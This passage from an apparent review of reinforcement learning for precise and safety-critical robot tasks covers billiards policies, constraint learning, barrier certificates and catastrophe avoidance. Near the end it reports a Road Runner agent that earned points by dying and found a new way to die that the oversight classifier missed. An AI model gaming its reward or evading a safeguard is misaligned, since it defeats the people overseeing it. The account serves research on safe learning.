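| in a box starting 0.5 m in front of the base | nearly 100% |

These figures are for three or more joints, since the policy learned the two-joint version easily. The size of the region cannot explain the pattern, because making the far box more than twice as tall left the success rate about the same, while ruling out high targets seemed to halve it. Lewis and colleagues infer that some parts of the workspace are harder to learn than others, and the usual benchmark resembles the easiest case.

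The study covers only one algorithm. The arm also started from a different posture in the unrestricted version, so the drop from 40% to 20% may not be due to the targets alone. The three restricted versions shared a starting posture, which makes the contrast between 20% and nearly 100% more convincing.

None of these tasks had a failure set, and missing a target caused no damage. The result still matters for dangerous tasks because their starting states and goals need the same scrutiny. If a robot always starts well away from the edge, a benchmark may never test the policy in states where one wrong action is fatal. A perfect safety score on that benchmark would reflect the choice of starting states as much as the policy.

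### Learning the constraint from people

All the methods so far assume that someone can write down what counts as unsafe. That is easy for a fall but much harder for "drives too close to pedestrians". Li and colleagues instead infer the cost function from human judgments. A person sees two trajectories, says which is safer, and labels each as safe or unsafe. They train a network on these answers to estimate a cost Ĉ for each trajectory, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

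The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

Li and colleagues object that this model is built to learn rankings, while a cost limit depends on averages. Suppose four trajectories have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 100. Estimates of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would rank them perfectly but give an average of 1.5 instead of 25.75. If the limit were 20, the policy would appear to meet it while actually exceeding it. Skewed costs like these are typical of dangerous tasks, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to incur further costs over the next few steps.

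Their remedy is a *dead zone*. The training loss pushes the estimated cost of unsafe trajectories above a margin δ rather than just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the distribution. They first train the network on a stored set of comparisons. Then, while the policy is learning, they collect a few new labels and adjust δ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share.

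The method was tested on six tasks from the Safety Gymnasium suite. On the navigation task *Goal*, with a cost limit of 20, the policy had an average true cost of 18.5, compared with 27.0 when the cost came from the standard Bradley-Terry model. On *Button*, with a limit of 40, the costs were 37.5 and 50.8. The standard model led to costs above the limit on five of the six tasks. Another preference-based method, RLSF, was too cautious, with a cost of only 8.2 on *Goal* but about a quarter of the return.

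The margin needs tuning. In tests on *Goal* and *Push*, a value of 1 worked best, while 0.1 left costs too high and 2 made the policy too cautious. Li and colleagues also assume that human feedback contains no noise or inconsistencies, which is a strong assumption for judgments about near misses. Even a constraint that matched people's preferences perfectly would permit the occasional disastrous episode, because it limits only expected cost. Someone also has to record or simulate accidents before people can label them as unsafe.

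## Why do standard policies miss when one exact action decides the outcome?

Even when a designer defines success exactly, the trained policy may rarely succeed. In billiards, the reward can be one point for sinking the ball, so a policy gains nothing by missing. Kim and colleagues trained three common algorithms on a simplified billiards table, and none learned to sink the ball from every position. Much of the difficulty comes from the shape of the policy's action distribution. A Gaussian policy's shots cluster around one centre, but the good shots lie in several narrow ranges separated by misses.

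### Billiards with a single decision

Kim and colleagues chose billiards because one or two degrees of aim can completely change where the balls end up, and a failed shot can leave the balls in positions that help an opponent. Billiards is also simple enough to draw. In their easiest version, the cue ball's starting position varies along one dimension, the force is fixed, and the policy chooses only the angle of the shot. The simulator then runs for 200 time steps without further input while the balls roll and collide.

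The reward for a shot is

r = 1 (if the target ball goes in) + 0.01·exp(−d_target²) + 0.01·(1 − exp(−d_cue²))

where d_target and d_cue are the shortest distances that the target ball and the cue ball come to any pocket. If the cue ball goes in, the reward is 0. The two small terms are reward shaping, which here favours near misses over wild ones. A miss earns at most 0.02 and a success about 1.01 or more, so a policy's average reward is nearly the same as its success rate.

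The cue ball's position and the shot angle are each a single number, so the reward for every shot can be plotted on a two-dimensional chart. Good shots form thin ridges because the required angle changes smoothly as the cue ball moves. Most positions have several good angles, since the player can aim for different pockets or use a cushion. Kim and colleagues count four distinct strategies in almost every position. Some ridges end abruptly where the shot would also sink the cue ball.

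### Too much scatter

Suppose a shot succeeds if its angle is within 1° of the ideal. A Gaussian policy whose mean is exactly right but whose standard deviation is 3° succeeds about 26% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 1° raises the success rate to about 68%, and reducing it to 0.5° raises it to about 95%.

Starting with a standard deviation of 0.5° would not help, because the policy first has to find the shot. If its mean is 20° off, a policy with a standard deviation of 3° hits less than once in a billion attempts. With a standard deviation of 20°, it hits about once in 41 attempts, which is enough to learn from but far too low a rate for the final policy. Training therefore has to start with a wide spread of actions and narrow it once the policy has found the shot.

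### The wrong centre

Now suppose that shots at 20° and at 60° both score. A policy that averages them shoots at 40° and misses.

A policy can settle on the average of two good actions even when the algorithm maximises expected reward. If the standard deviation is 20° or more, the mean with the highest chance of success is exactly 40°, midway between the good angles of 20° and 60°, because the scatter from there reaches both. The success rate is at most 4.8%, but moving the mean in either direction lowers it. Once the standard deviation falls below 20°, half the distance between the two angles, there are two best means, one on each side of 40°, and the policy has to move to one side to reach either. With a standard deviation of 10°, a policy centred on 40° succeeds about 2% of the time and one centred on 20° about 8%.

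He, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, found this behaviour in a one-step problem with two reward peaks. The best Gaussian was centred between the peaks over a range of weights on SAC's bonus for randomness, while a policy built from two Gaussians covered both peaks. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for a similar problem that, under its own algorithm, a Gaussian that starts midway between two distant rewards keeps its mean there. Its variance shrinks with every update, so the policy increasingly concentrates on a useless action.

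A third kind of averaging happens across states. Suppose 20° is the only good angle when the cue ball is at the left end of its range, and 60° is the only good angle when it is at the right end. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so the policy's mean angle has to pass through 40° somewhere in between. Training can make the change steep, but the policy will still miss from the positions where it happens, even without noise.

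### How each algorithm failed

The third algorithm that Kim and colleagues tested was *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), which treats reinforcement learning as a form of imitation. It stores past shots, weights them by how well they turned out, and fits the policy to the weighted shots. The weight of a shot a taken in state s is

W(s, a) = exp(A/β), with A = R − V(s)

R is the return of the shot, and V(s) is the return that a second network predicts for that state. The *advantage* A = R − V(s) is positive when the shot did better than predicted. The temperature β controls how much more weight good shots get.

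By default, AWR also keeps the amount of scatter fixed. The best-fitting mean is then the weighted average of the stored actions, so equal numbers of successes at 20° and 60° move it towards 40°. On the billiards table, this version of AWR captured only the rough shape of the ridges. When Kim and colleagues let it learn the amount of scatter, it followed the ridges more closely but jumped between them as the cue ball moved.

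PPO also jumped from ridge to ridge and missed from several positions. SAC's shots stayed too scattered, and Kim and colleagues suggest its entropy bonus as a possible cause.

The evidence for these failures is a set of plots of the converged policies drawn over the reward landscape. The visible jumps and scatter show convincingly how the policies failed, but the plots are weaker evidence that the algorithms could not have done better. Kim and colleagues took PPO and SAC from a popular software library and describe no search over the algorithms' settings. They give no success rates for either algorithm, and a plot of a converged policy does not show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

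### How much of this is entropy?

A short calculation shows that the entropy explanation for SAC is plausible. With a tolerance of ±1°, a centred Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5° succeeds 95% of the time and has an entropy of about 0.73. Shooting in a completely random direction succeeds 0.6% of the time and has an entropy of ln 360 ≈ 5.89. If a hit earns 1 and SAC's entropy bonus has weight α, random shooting gets the higher score once α exceeds

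(0.954 − 0.006)/(5.89 − 0.73) ≈ 0.18

Haarnoja and colleagues' version of SAC adjusts α automatically to keep the entropy from falling below a target of −1 per action dimension, with actions scaled to run from −1 to 1. A Gaussian with that entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09, or 16° if the range represents a full circle. Even a perfectly centred policy would then hit only about 5% of the time. After training, one can remove the noise and use the mean action, but the policy still has to learn that mean from widely scattered shots.

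Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, tested the entropy explanation on tasks with more than one step. In their smallest example, the first action leads to either a good or a bad state. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. When actions run from −1 to 1 and α = 1, SAC values a state at ln ∫ exp(Q(a)) da, where Q(a) is the value of action a. Ignoring the slight discount, that gives

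good state: ln(0.2·e¹ + 1.8·e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61

bad state: ln(2·e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31

SAC's objective therefore favours the state in which the agent always loses, because acting randomly there does not reduce its reward. In training, SAC did choose this bad state, while PPO chose the good one. More training would not correct SAC's choice, which is optimal for the objective it maximises.

Zhang and colleagues found that PPO also controlled a simulated fast car, quadrotor and four-legged robot better than SAC. When they modified SAC to ignore the entropy bonus wherever it distorted the estimated values too much, it performed better on the car and the quadrotor. This is good evidence that entropy caused those failures. But SAC beat PPO on three other tasks, because entropy can also keep a learner from settling on a poor solution.

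In billiards, SAC has no later state to drift into, so its entropy bonus can hurt it only by scattering its shots. AWR has no entropy bonus and still missed, so entropy can't be the whole explanation.

### Success rates on a second pool table

Schiøtt, Petersen and Papadopoulos (2025), in *pix2pockets*, report numerical results, which the plots lack. They built a different pool simulator, in which the policy chooses both the angle and the power of a shot, and trained standard algorithms with default settings for 500,000 steps each. The easier task is to sink the cue ball, and the harder one is to use it to sink another ball.

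| Algorithm | Sink the cue ball | Sink a second ball with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random shots | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| PPO | 84.6% | 1.1% |
| SAC | 88.6% | 9.9% |
| DDPG | 99.8% | 5.5% |
| TD3, a refinement of DDPG | 97.4% | 6.3% |
| A2C, a simpler relative of PPO | 35.0% | 0.0% |

The two tasks use largely the same algorithms and library but require different precision. Schiøtt and colleagues report that an accuracy of 0.25° is enough to sink the cue ball, while shots involving a second ball need about 0.01°. A collision magnifies errors because a small shift in the cue ball's contact point changes the other ball's direction. SAC did best on the harder task, which suggests that its randomness is not the main obstacle, although no algorithm reached 10%.

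PPO's main problem was finding the angle. When Schiøtt and colleagues used geometry to compute which angles could sink a ball and let PPO choose only among those, its success rate on the harder task rose from 1.1% to 63%, or to 68.5% when the options included shots off the cushions. A simple rule that picked the easiest of these shots, with no learning, succeeded 98.7% of the time.

Since the geometric rule succeeds at billiards, training a network for the game needs a justification. Kim and colleagues argue that searching for a shot takes computing time at every turn, whereas a trained network produces one in a single pass. This speed matters less in billiards, where the balls lie still while the player thinks, than in returning a tennis serve. The geometric rule also depends on idealised physics. In Schiøtt and colleagues' simulator, the cue always strikes the centre of the ball and every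 collision is perfectly elastic.

### How SCOOT narrows its aim

Kim and colleagues propose a modified AWR called State-Conditioned Shooting (SCOOT). In each round, the current policy takes 128 shots. SCOOT adds them to a store of the latest 3,200, updates the value network V, and refits the policy to the stored shots. Keeping old shots matters because good ones are rare. If only a 2° range out of 360° scores, 128 random shots have a 49% chance of containing no success, and an algorithm that discards old data may forget the last success.

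The first change is to fit the policy only to *elite samples*, the stored shots whose return exceeded V(s), with the advantage A itself as the weight. Suppose five out of 100 shots from similar positions went in, the rest missed completely, and V predicts 0.05. With β = 1, AWR gives each success a weight of 2.59 and each miss 0.95. The 95 misses together hold 87.5% of the total weight, so the policy mostly imitates failure. A smaller β would reduce their share but needs tuning. Elite selection removes these misses and needs no β.

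The second change replaces the single Gaussian with a *mixture of experts*, a weighted sum of several:

π(a|s) = Σ p_h(s)·N(a; μ_h(s), σ²)

Each component h, or *head*, has its own mean μ_h, and p_h(s) is the probability of using that head in state s. In the earlier example, a mixture with two heads at 20° and 60°, each with a standard deviation of 0.5°, would succeed 95% of the time. The mixture also solves the crossing problem, because the probability can shift from one head to the other as the cue ball moves, without either head passing through 40°.

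On its own, the mixture did not work well, because the heads tended to gather on the same central ridges. Kim and colleagues therefore added *distance regularisation*, a penalty for heads that come too close together:

L = max(0, 1 − (1/d)·min‖μ_i − μ_j‖/σ)

The minimum is over all pairs of heads. With d = 1, as in the experiments, the penalty applies when the means of two heads are less than one standard deviation apart. If σ is 5° and the closest two heads are 2° apart, L is 0.6. The heads are also evenly spaced across the action space initially, since the penalty may be ineffective or unstable if they overlap then.

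The last addition is a three-stage curriculum. In the first stage, only the means can change, so the heads move towards nearby ridges while the sampled actions remain widely scattered. In the second stage, the standard deviation can also shrink, which concentrates the samples around the means. SCOOT learns the probabilities p_h only in the third stage, because if it learned them from the start, one head could take nearly all the probability before the others had found good actions.

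### What SCOOT achieved

With one state dimension and one action dimension, four heads closely followed the four main ridges by the end of the second stage. In the third stage, the policy stopped using two of the heads, so it did no harm when they drifted away. The final policy favoured ridges that were continuous over many cue-ball positions. This makes sense for a network, since a shot that works from one position needs only a small adjustment to work from the next.

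Kim and colleagues compared the full algorithm with partial versions over 10 training runs with 2,048 random positions each, and the full version performed better. The evidence that SCOOT outperforms ordinary AWR is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it outperforms PPO and SAC.

Kim and colleagues then let the cue ball start anywhere on the table and let the policy choose the force as well as the direction. With eight heads and 72 hours of training on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, the policy succeeded about 75% of the time. Most of its misses came from too much force or a slightly wrong angle. Further training still helped, but so slowly that they considered it impractical.

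That result is for a single target ball. When they added more target balls and varied their positions, they could not train a policy that performed solidly. They suspect that the larger space of situations, the network's limited capacity and the extra collisions all contribute, but they did not test these explanations separately. SCOOT improves aim on small problems but has not been shown to scale.

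### When one Gaussian fails despite feedback

Billiards combines several narrow peaks with a single chance to act. *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2023) studies a task that also has several good actions but allows corrections. A robot pushes a box across a table to a given position and orientation. It chooses the pusher's velocity 30 times a second for up to ten seconds. To turn the box far enough, it sometimes has to stop pushing and move round to push from another side. Continuing to push and moving round can both be sensible, but an average of the two may neither push the box usefully nor get the pusher to another side.

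Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues compared Gaussian versions of PPO and SAC with a version of PPO that divides each of the two velocities into 11 values and assigns each value its own probability. This *categorical* distribution can have several peaks. Only the categorical policies learned the task. The best one succeeded in over 98% of training episodes, with tolerances of 0.75 cm and about 10°. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 73 of 75 attempts.

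In an easier version of the task, meant to show why the Gaussian policies failed, the pusher started behind the box and only small rotations were required. Gaussian PPO stayed below 80% and then collapsed. SAC reached 90% when the starting and target orientations were limited to ±45°, but not when the limit was raised to ±90°. Larger rotations are likely to require the pusher to change sides, so this result supports the explanation that a single Gaussian cannot explore both options at once. The comparison with the categorical policy is not perfectly controlled, because that policy also has a small, fixed set of actions.

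Dividing actions into 11 values works for pushing because the robot can correct itself. Neighbouring velocities differ by 2 cm/s, so at 30 decisions a second, the resulting movements differ by less than a millimetre per decision. But in pool, 11 shot directions would be 33° apart. Schiøtt and colleagues used 36,000 angles instead, but a policy with that many options seldom samples the right one.

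### One-shot tasks that standard policies can learn

A standard policy can succeed even when it has only one chance to act. Kasaei, Voncina and Kasaei (2026), in *Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments*, trained a simulated robot to throw an object into a basket in a single action, with up to five obstacles in the scene. Ordinary SAC, given a suitable map of the obstacles, succeeded in 92% to 97% of throws with the object it had trained on.

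The throwing task is easier than billiards. A basket is a much wider target than a pocket that a ball must reach through a collision. A person had also guided the robot through a throw beforehand, so the policy only had to adjust four numbers, such as the moment of release. The reward for a miss rises as the object lands closer to the basket, so the policy can learn from misses too. Kasaei and colleagues didn't test which of these mattered most, but they did vary the basket's width on the real robot. With three obstacles, the policy landed 14 of 20 throws in a basket of the simulated size and 18 of 20 in one about 1.5 times as wide.

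Policies can learn tasks that require high precision if they can adjust to feedback as they move. *InsertAnything* (2026) trains policies to put parts into tight holes this way. The success rate stayed near zero when training targeted the bottom of the hole from the start, but reached 96.5% when the bottom became the target only in a second stage. The final task required the same precision in both cases, so the difference was whether the policy could find the solution during training.

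### Have newer policies overtaken these results?

Policies that can represent several good actions have improved much since 2022, but there is little evidence yet that they solve tasks where one exact action decides the outcome. The closest recent test is by He and colleagues, who returned to mixtures of Gaussians within SAC. An early version of SAC used such mixtures, and He and colleagues think later versions dropped them because they were hard to train. With a single Gaussian, the action can be written as the mean plus scaled noise, so one can calculate directly how changing the mean affects the estimated value. This calculation no longer works when the policy must first pick a component at random. He and colleagues instead evaluate an action from every component and weight the results by the components' probabilities.

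On 100 artificial one-step problems with several reward peaks, the mixtures found the highest peak more often than single Gaussians did, but on 57 common control tasks the two performed about equally well on average. The mixtures again had a clear advantage in three classic control problems when He and colleagues removed the reward for partial progress. They found that such rewards smooth the estimated values and leave fewer peaks. This helps explain why the single Gaussian remains standard, since its weakness rarely shows on the usual benchmarks.

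*Diffusion* and *flow* policies are more flexible still. They transform random noise into an action, usually over several steps, so the resulting distribution can have almost any shape. But they are slower. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that diffusion policies need 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, compared with one for a Gaussian. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge et al., 2025) showed that a relative of PPO can train such policies from scratch, and that they outperform Gaussians, especially when the policy receives little information about its goal.

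A policy that can represent several peaks may still lose them during training. *PolicyFlow* (2026) tests policies in a square with six goals. Gaussian PPO reached only some of the goals, as did two earlier diffusion and flow methods, including McAllister and colleagues'. A flow policy covered all six well only with an added term that rewards variety. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning diffusion policies with reinforcement learning similarly narrows their range of solutions, even as their success rises. SCOOT's heads also bunched together before Kim and colleagues added a penalty for it.

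For a one-shot task, though, covering every peak is useful mainly during the search. A billiards player needs only one good shot, and SCOOT performed no worse when two of its heads drifted away. Success depends on how tightly the policy concentrates on the peak it uses, and tests of how many goals a policy reaches do not measure that.

Practical systems for precise work still rely on feedback. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) describes a robot that assembles parts with tolerances below a millimetre. A diffusion policy trained on 100 human demonstrations per shape brings the part near the hole. Ordinary SAC, whose policy is less flexible, then learns the insertion from camera images and touch, typically in about 30 minutes of practice with a person stepping in when needed. During insertion, the SAC policy can correct its movement ten times a second.

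The work most like SCOOT is research on robot skills. *Specializing Versatile Skill Libraries using Local Mixture of Experts* (2021) had already used a mixture to throw a ball into a cup whose position varied in two dimensions. *Acquiring Diverse Skills using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Experts* (2024) extends the approach to more flexible experts for tasks such as table tennis. Both support assigning different situations to different experts, but their targets, a cup or a region of a table, are larger than the 0.01° window in Schiøtt and colleagues' simulator.

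Billiards with several balls therefore remains a useful open test for diffusion and flow policies. *FlowRL* (2026) compares many ways of training diffusion policies on locomotion and other standard control suites. It lists sparse-reward tasks and understanding the optimization landscape of these policies as open problems.

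## What goes wrong while a policy learns a task with unforgiving failures?

A missed shot on a simulated pool table does no damage, so a policy can miss millions of times as it learns. Failures during training matter more when a mistake drops a robot on the floor or drives a car into a wall, and ordinary training keeps producing them. Exploration noise can push a system past the point where it can recover, and the penalty for the failure may come too late to discourage the action that caused it. Even a policy that has learned to avoid failure can start failing again, either because further training erases what it learned or because one small update to its weights changes its behaviour abruptly.

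### Learning about a danger by running into it

Suppose a robot stands in front of two identical doors. One leads to a charging station, where it earns 1 point per minute forever. The other opens onto a stairwell, where it falls and breaks. No learning algorithm can give the robot better than even odds of choosing correctly, because it can't observe any difference between the doors beforehand. If it stays where it is, it earns nothing.

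Learning by trial and error works well when a learner can recover from its mistakes, because it can still approach the best possible average reward by improving later. After an irreversible failure, such as a fall down a stairwell, later improvement doesn't help. To reliably avoid its first such failure, a learner needs information from a source other than its own failures.

PPO and SAC are *model-free* algorithms, which means they learn a policy without learning to predict the physics. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free algorithm avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one.

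Luo and Ma's experiments show how many times a policy can fail while learning such a task. They built a cart-pole task called *Swing*, in addition to *Upright*, *Tilt* and *Move*. The reward in *Swing* is the square of the pole's angle, and the episode fails if the pole leans more than about 86° or the cart moves more than 0.9 units from the centre. The policy therefore gets the most reward by swinging the pole close to the limit. Of the four tasks, only *Upright* has its high rewards away from the safety boundary.

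Each failure ended the episode with a reward of −30, the penalty that worked best for SAC. SAC earned the highest total reward on *Move* and *Swing*, but it failed often while learning. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces a cost limit while restricting each policy update, found a safe policy in some runs and kept failing in others until its computing budget ran out. The earlier safe-learning methods failed dozens of times even on the pendulum.

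One of those methods, Recovery RL, trains a *recovery policy* for safety alongside the policy that pursues reward. On real robots, the recovery policy can also save a person from having to reset the machine, but it has to take over before the system reaches an irrecoverable state.

Recovery RL uses examples of danger to learn when to intervene. Luo and Ma gave it 40,000 steps of stored experience, including unsafe trajectories, and did not count the failures in that data. It still had about as many unsafe trajectories as SAC on three tasks and more than any other method on *Swing*.

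### How CRABS certifies a region before exploring it

Luo and Ma's method, Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL (CRABS), had no failures in four runs on each of the four tasks. It starts with a policy that is safe but earns very little reward, and gradually enlarges the region in which it explores.

CRABS marks out this region with a *barrier certificate*, a function h that assigns a number to every state. For a given policy, h must meet three conditions:

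- h is at least 0 in the starting state.
- h is below 0 in every failure state.
- If h is at least 0 in the current state, it is also at least 0 in every state that the policy might reach in the next step.

A policy that meets these conditions starts in the region where h ≥ 0, never leaves it and so never fails.

For example, if the cart's policy is to brake fully until it stops, h = d − v²/10 is a barrier certificate, where d is the distance to the edge and v is the speed. If the cart has gone over the edge, h is negative. During full braking, each metre travelled lowers both d and v²/10 by 1, so h stays constant and cannot become negative.

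The certificate also shows which exploratory actions are safe. At 10 m/s and 10.5 m from the edge, h is 0.5. The cart can try braking at 3 m/s² for a tenth of a second, because h stays positive, at about 0.1. Braking at 2 m/s² for the same time would lower h to about −0.1, so the cart must choose another action.

CRABS does not start with a formula for stopping distance. It learns the certificate, the physics and the policy together, repeating four steps:

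1. **Explore.** A noisy version of the current policy proposes several actions. CRABS executes one that should keep h from becoming negative. If it finds none, it uses the certified policy's own action.
2. **Learn the physics.** CRABS trains several neural networks to predict the next state. If they disagree, it treats every prediction as possible.
3. **Update the certificate.** CRABS searches for states where h ≥ 0 but a predicted next state has h < 0, and adjusts h to remove these counterexamples. An extra term in the training objective discourages the certified region from shrinking.
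4. **Improve the policy.** A modified version of SAC increases the reward, while further training on the worst counterexamples keeps the policy inside the certified region.

The search in step 3 needs to enforce only the condition on the next state, because the formula for h takes care of the other two:

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s)

Here f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a fixed function that is near 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in failure states. At the start, h is about 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31. In a failure state, B makes h negative whatever the network's weights.

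As CRABS collects data, its physics networks' predictions agree over a wider range of states, so it can certify more of them as safe. It can predict a failure that has never happened in training because its predictions extend slightly beyond the data. For example, if the pole has leaned by at most 15° so far, the model only has to predict correctly what happens at 17° before CRABS explores there.

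Luo and Ma got much worse results with a fixed, hand-written certificate. The policy earned little reward and failed many times. The certificate apparently has to suit both the policy and CRABS's current model of the physics.

Four clean runs per task are encouraging but do not prove safety. The search can miss a counterexample, and neural networks can agree and still be wrong. Luo and Ma therefore do not claim a formal guarantee.

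Their tasks also have only two to four state variables. With more variables, the method needs much more data to predict long trajectories accurately. It also needs a safe starting policy, which is easy to find for a cart-pole but may take substantial work to find for a humanoid.

### When the mistake comes long before the failure

Eisele and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The walker fails if its torso leans more than about 52° or its height leaves a permitted range. The upper height limit makes the task hard to learn because once the walker is in the air, no action can undo a push-off that was too strong.

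Suppose a body leaves the ground 10 cm below the limit, moving upwards at 1.5 m/s. It will rise 11.5 cm before gravity stops it, so it will cross the limit about a tenth of a second after take-off. At 125 decisions a second, the controller makes about 12 decisions in that time, none of which can prevent the failure. At a take-off speed of 1.4 m/s, the body would have stayed just below the limit.

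A learning algorithm has to work out which action deserves the blame, a problem known as *credit assignment*. In Q-learning, a function Q(s, a) estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The first failure lowers the estimate only for the last action before it. That change can then lower the estimate for the action before that, and so on. With 12 useless actions in between, the penalty needs at least 12 further rounds of updates to reach the push-off.

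The maximum over actions can delay the penalty for the push-off even more, because the value of an airborne state stays high until the estimates for all its actions are low, including actions the policy has never tried. Algorithms that use the whole return after each action penalise the push-off immediately, but at first they also penalise the 12 harmless actions that followed it.

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if an agent can still prevent it just before it happens. In the video game Pong, an agent can keep its paddle out of a forbidden part of the screen by turning back at the last moment. But an agent about to lose a point may have made the decisive error hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments so that a human overseer could prevent each one without being skilled at the game.

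Eisele and colleagues propose Dyna-SAuR, which trains a *safety filter* to correct actions early. In each state, the filter divides actions into permitted and forbidden ones. If the main policy chooses a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the walker stays safe and the learned physics model remains reliable. If either condition fails, the run ends and the filter receives a penalty of 100.

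The filter trains entirely inside the physics model, so it can fail there without damaging anything. To deal with the delay, Eisele and colleagues start many simulated runs from states 20 to 100 steps before an earlier simulated failure, when correction may still be possible. These states make up 45% of the walker's starting states. When they removed both these and the starting states taken from high-reward runs, the walker failed more often and received less reward.

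On the walker and a cart-pole task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. It failed at most once in each cart-pole run. On the walker, its return was similar to that of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

These counts leave out earlier experience. The walker's physics model needed 4,000,000 steps of initial data, collected without safety constraints, compared with 40,000 for each later round of learning. The other methods could use the same amount of initial experience, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But on a real robot, an engineer would have to count the falls during those initial steps too, unless suitable records already existed.

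### Forgetting a disaster that no longer happens

Once a policy stops crashing, it no longer produces examples of crashes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that this can make the policy unsafe again. A neural network can lose earlier learning as it trains on new data (*catastrophic forgetting*). If the new data contain no crashes, nothing prevents the estimated values of dangerous actions from drifting upwards.

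Suppose an algorithm keeps its latest million steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of 32. If the policy crashes once every 100,000 steps, the buffer contains ten crashes, and about one batch in 3,125 includes one. If the policy then avoids crashing for a million steps, the buffer no longer contains any crashes.

Lipton and colleagues studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning. The networks kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they were training, both in cart-pole balancing and even in a toy problem with one state variable and two actions.

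A larger penalty does not solve this problem, because it stops affecting training once the last example of failure leaves the replay buffer. A large enough penalty provably makes failure suboptimal, but the network may still forget the penalty.

The clearest measurements come from Saunders and colleagues' 2017 experiment with Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the paddle moving too close to the bottom of the screen. A human blocked such moves for the first few hours of training, then a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over. The learning algorithm, A3C, received a penalty for every blocked attempt. After its policy had mastered the game, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

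To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues separately turned off learning and random action selection.

| How the policy chose actions | Was it still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| at random, using its learned probabilities | yes | 0.012 |
| always the most probable action | yes | 0.079 |
| at random, using its learned probabilities | no | 0.003 |
| always the most probable action | no | 0 |

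Attempts became more frequent when the policy always took the most probable action while still learning, which suggests that random choices were not the main cause. Freezing the weights reduced the rate of attempts to a quarter with random choices and to zero without them.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting is the cause. The result fits that explanation, but freezing the weights also prevents every other kind of harmful update. The zero may also partly depend on when they froze the network, since a policy frozen while its catastrophic probability was 0.3 would not have been safe.

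Pong is also a video game, not a motion-control task. The policy chooses from a small set of moves, and the paddle can always reverse direction before it is too late. The cart-pole result from Lipton and colleagues is closer to robotics, although it concerns DQNs rather than PPO or SAC.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, stores dangerous experience separately. Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm adds the preceding k states to a danger set and the episode's earlier states to a safe set. A second network, the *fear model* F, learns to estimate the probability that a catastrophe will follow within k steps. Half of its training examples come from the danger set, however rare catastrophes have become. The algorithm then subtracts λF(s′) from the usual Q-learning target, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

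This also shortens the delay between a mistake and its penalty, because the penalty applies up to k steps before the catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues found that if k is too small, the fear model gives a warning only when the catastrophe is already unavoidable, and the method does not seem to help.

On the toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. The method also improved results on several Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. But the agent has to experience some catastrophes before it learns to avoid them, so the method can't prevent the first ones.

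Lipton and colleagues also prove that the method lowers average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is perfect, and an optimal policy visits dangerous states with probability at most ε. This bound is useful when good policies keep well away from danger. In a task like *Tilt*, however, the best policy may spend nearly all its time in states that the fear model labels as dangerous. ε would then be close to 1, and with λ at least 1, the agent could lose almost all its reward without violating the bound.

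With a permanent safeguard, safety doesn't depend on the policy retaining what it learned about avoiding catastrophes. In Pong, the classifier trained by Saunders and colleagues blocked every catastrophe, even when the policy had previously been rewarded for causing them.

The safeguard worked less well in Road Runner, a game in which the policy could earn extra points by dying at a particular moment and repeating the first level. A policy that earns more by failing tends to find gaps in its safeguard. An early version of the classifier blocked the known form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the policy found another way to die, at the top of the screen, which the classifier failed to recognise. Correcting the training labels and retraining the classifier reduced deaths to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

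Human oversight also takes much longer when catastrophes are rare. In Pong, the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes. One observation in 166 was catastrophic and the human took 0.8 s per observation, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). If only one observation in 100,000 had been catastrophic, collecting them would have taken 110 days.

### When a small update ruins a working policy

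A policy can forget gradually, but it may also collapse after one small update. Plotting the return over the network's weights instead of over its actions shows how this happens. Rahn and colleagues' *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* studies this *return landscape* in continuous control.

Suppose the policy for the cart has a single parameter b, the distance from the edge at which it starts to brake fully. The cart is moving at 10 m/s, so it stops b − 10 metres from the edge. It earns 10 points minus that distance, or −100 if it goes over:

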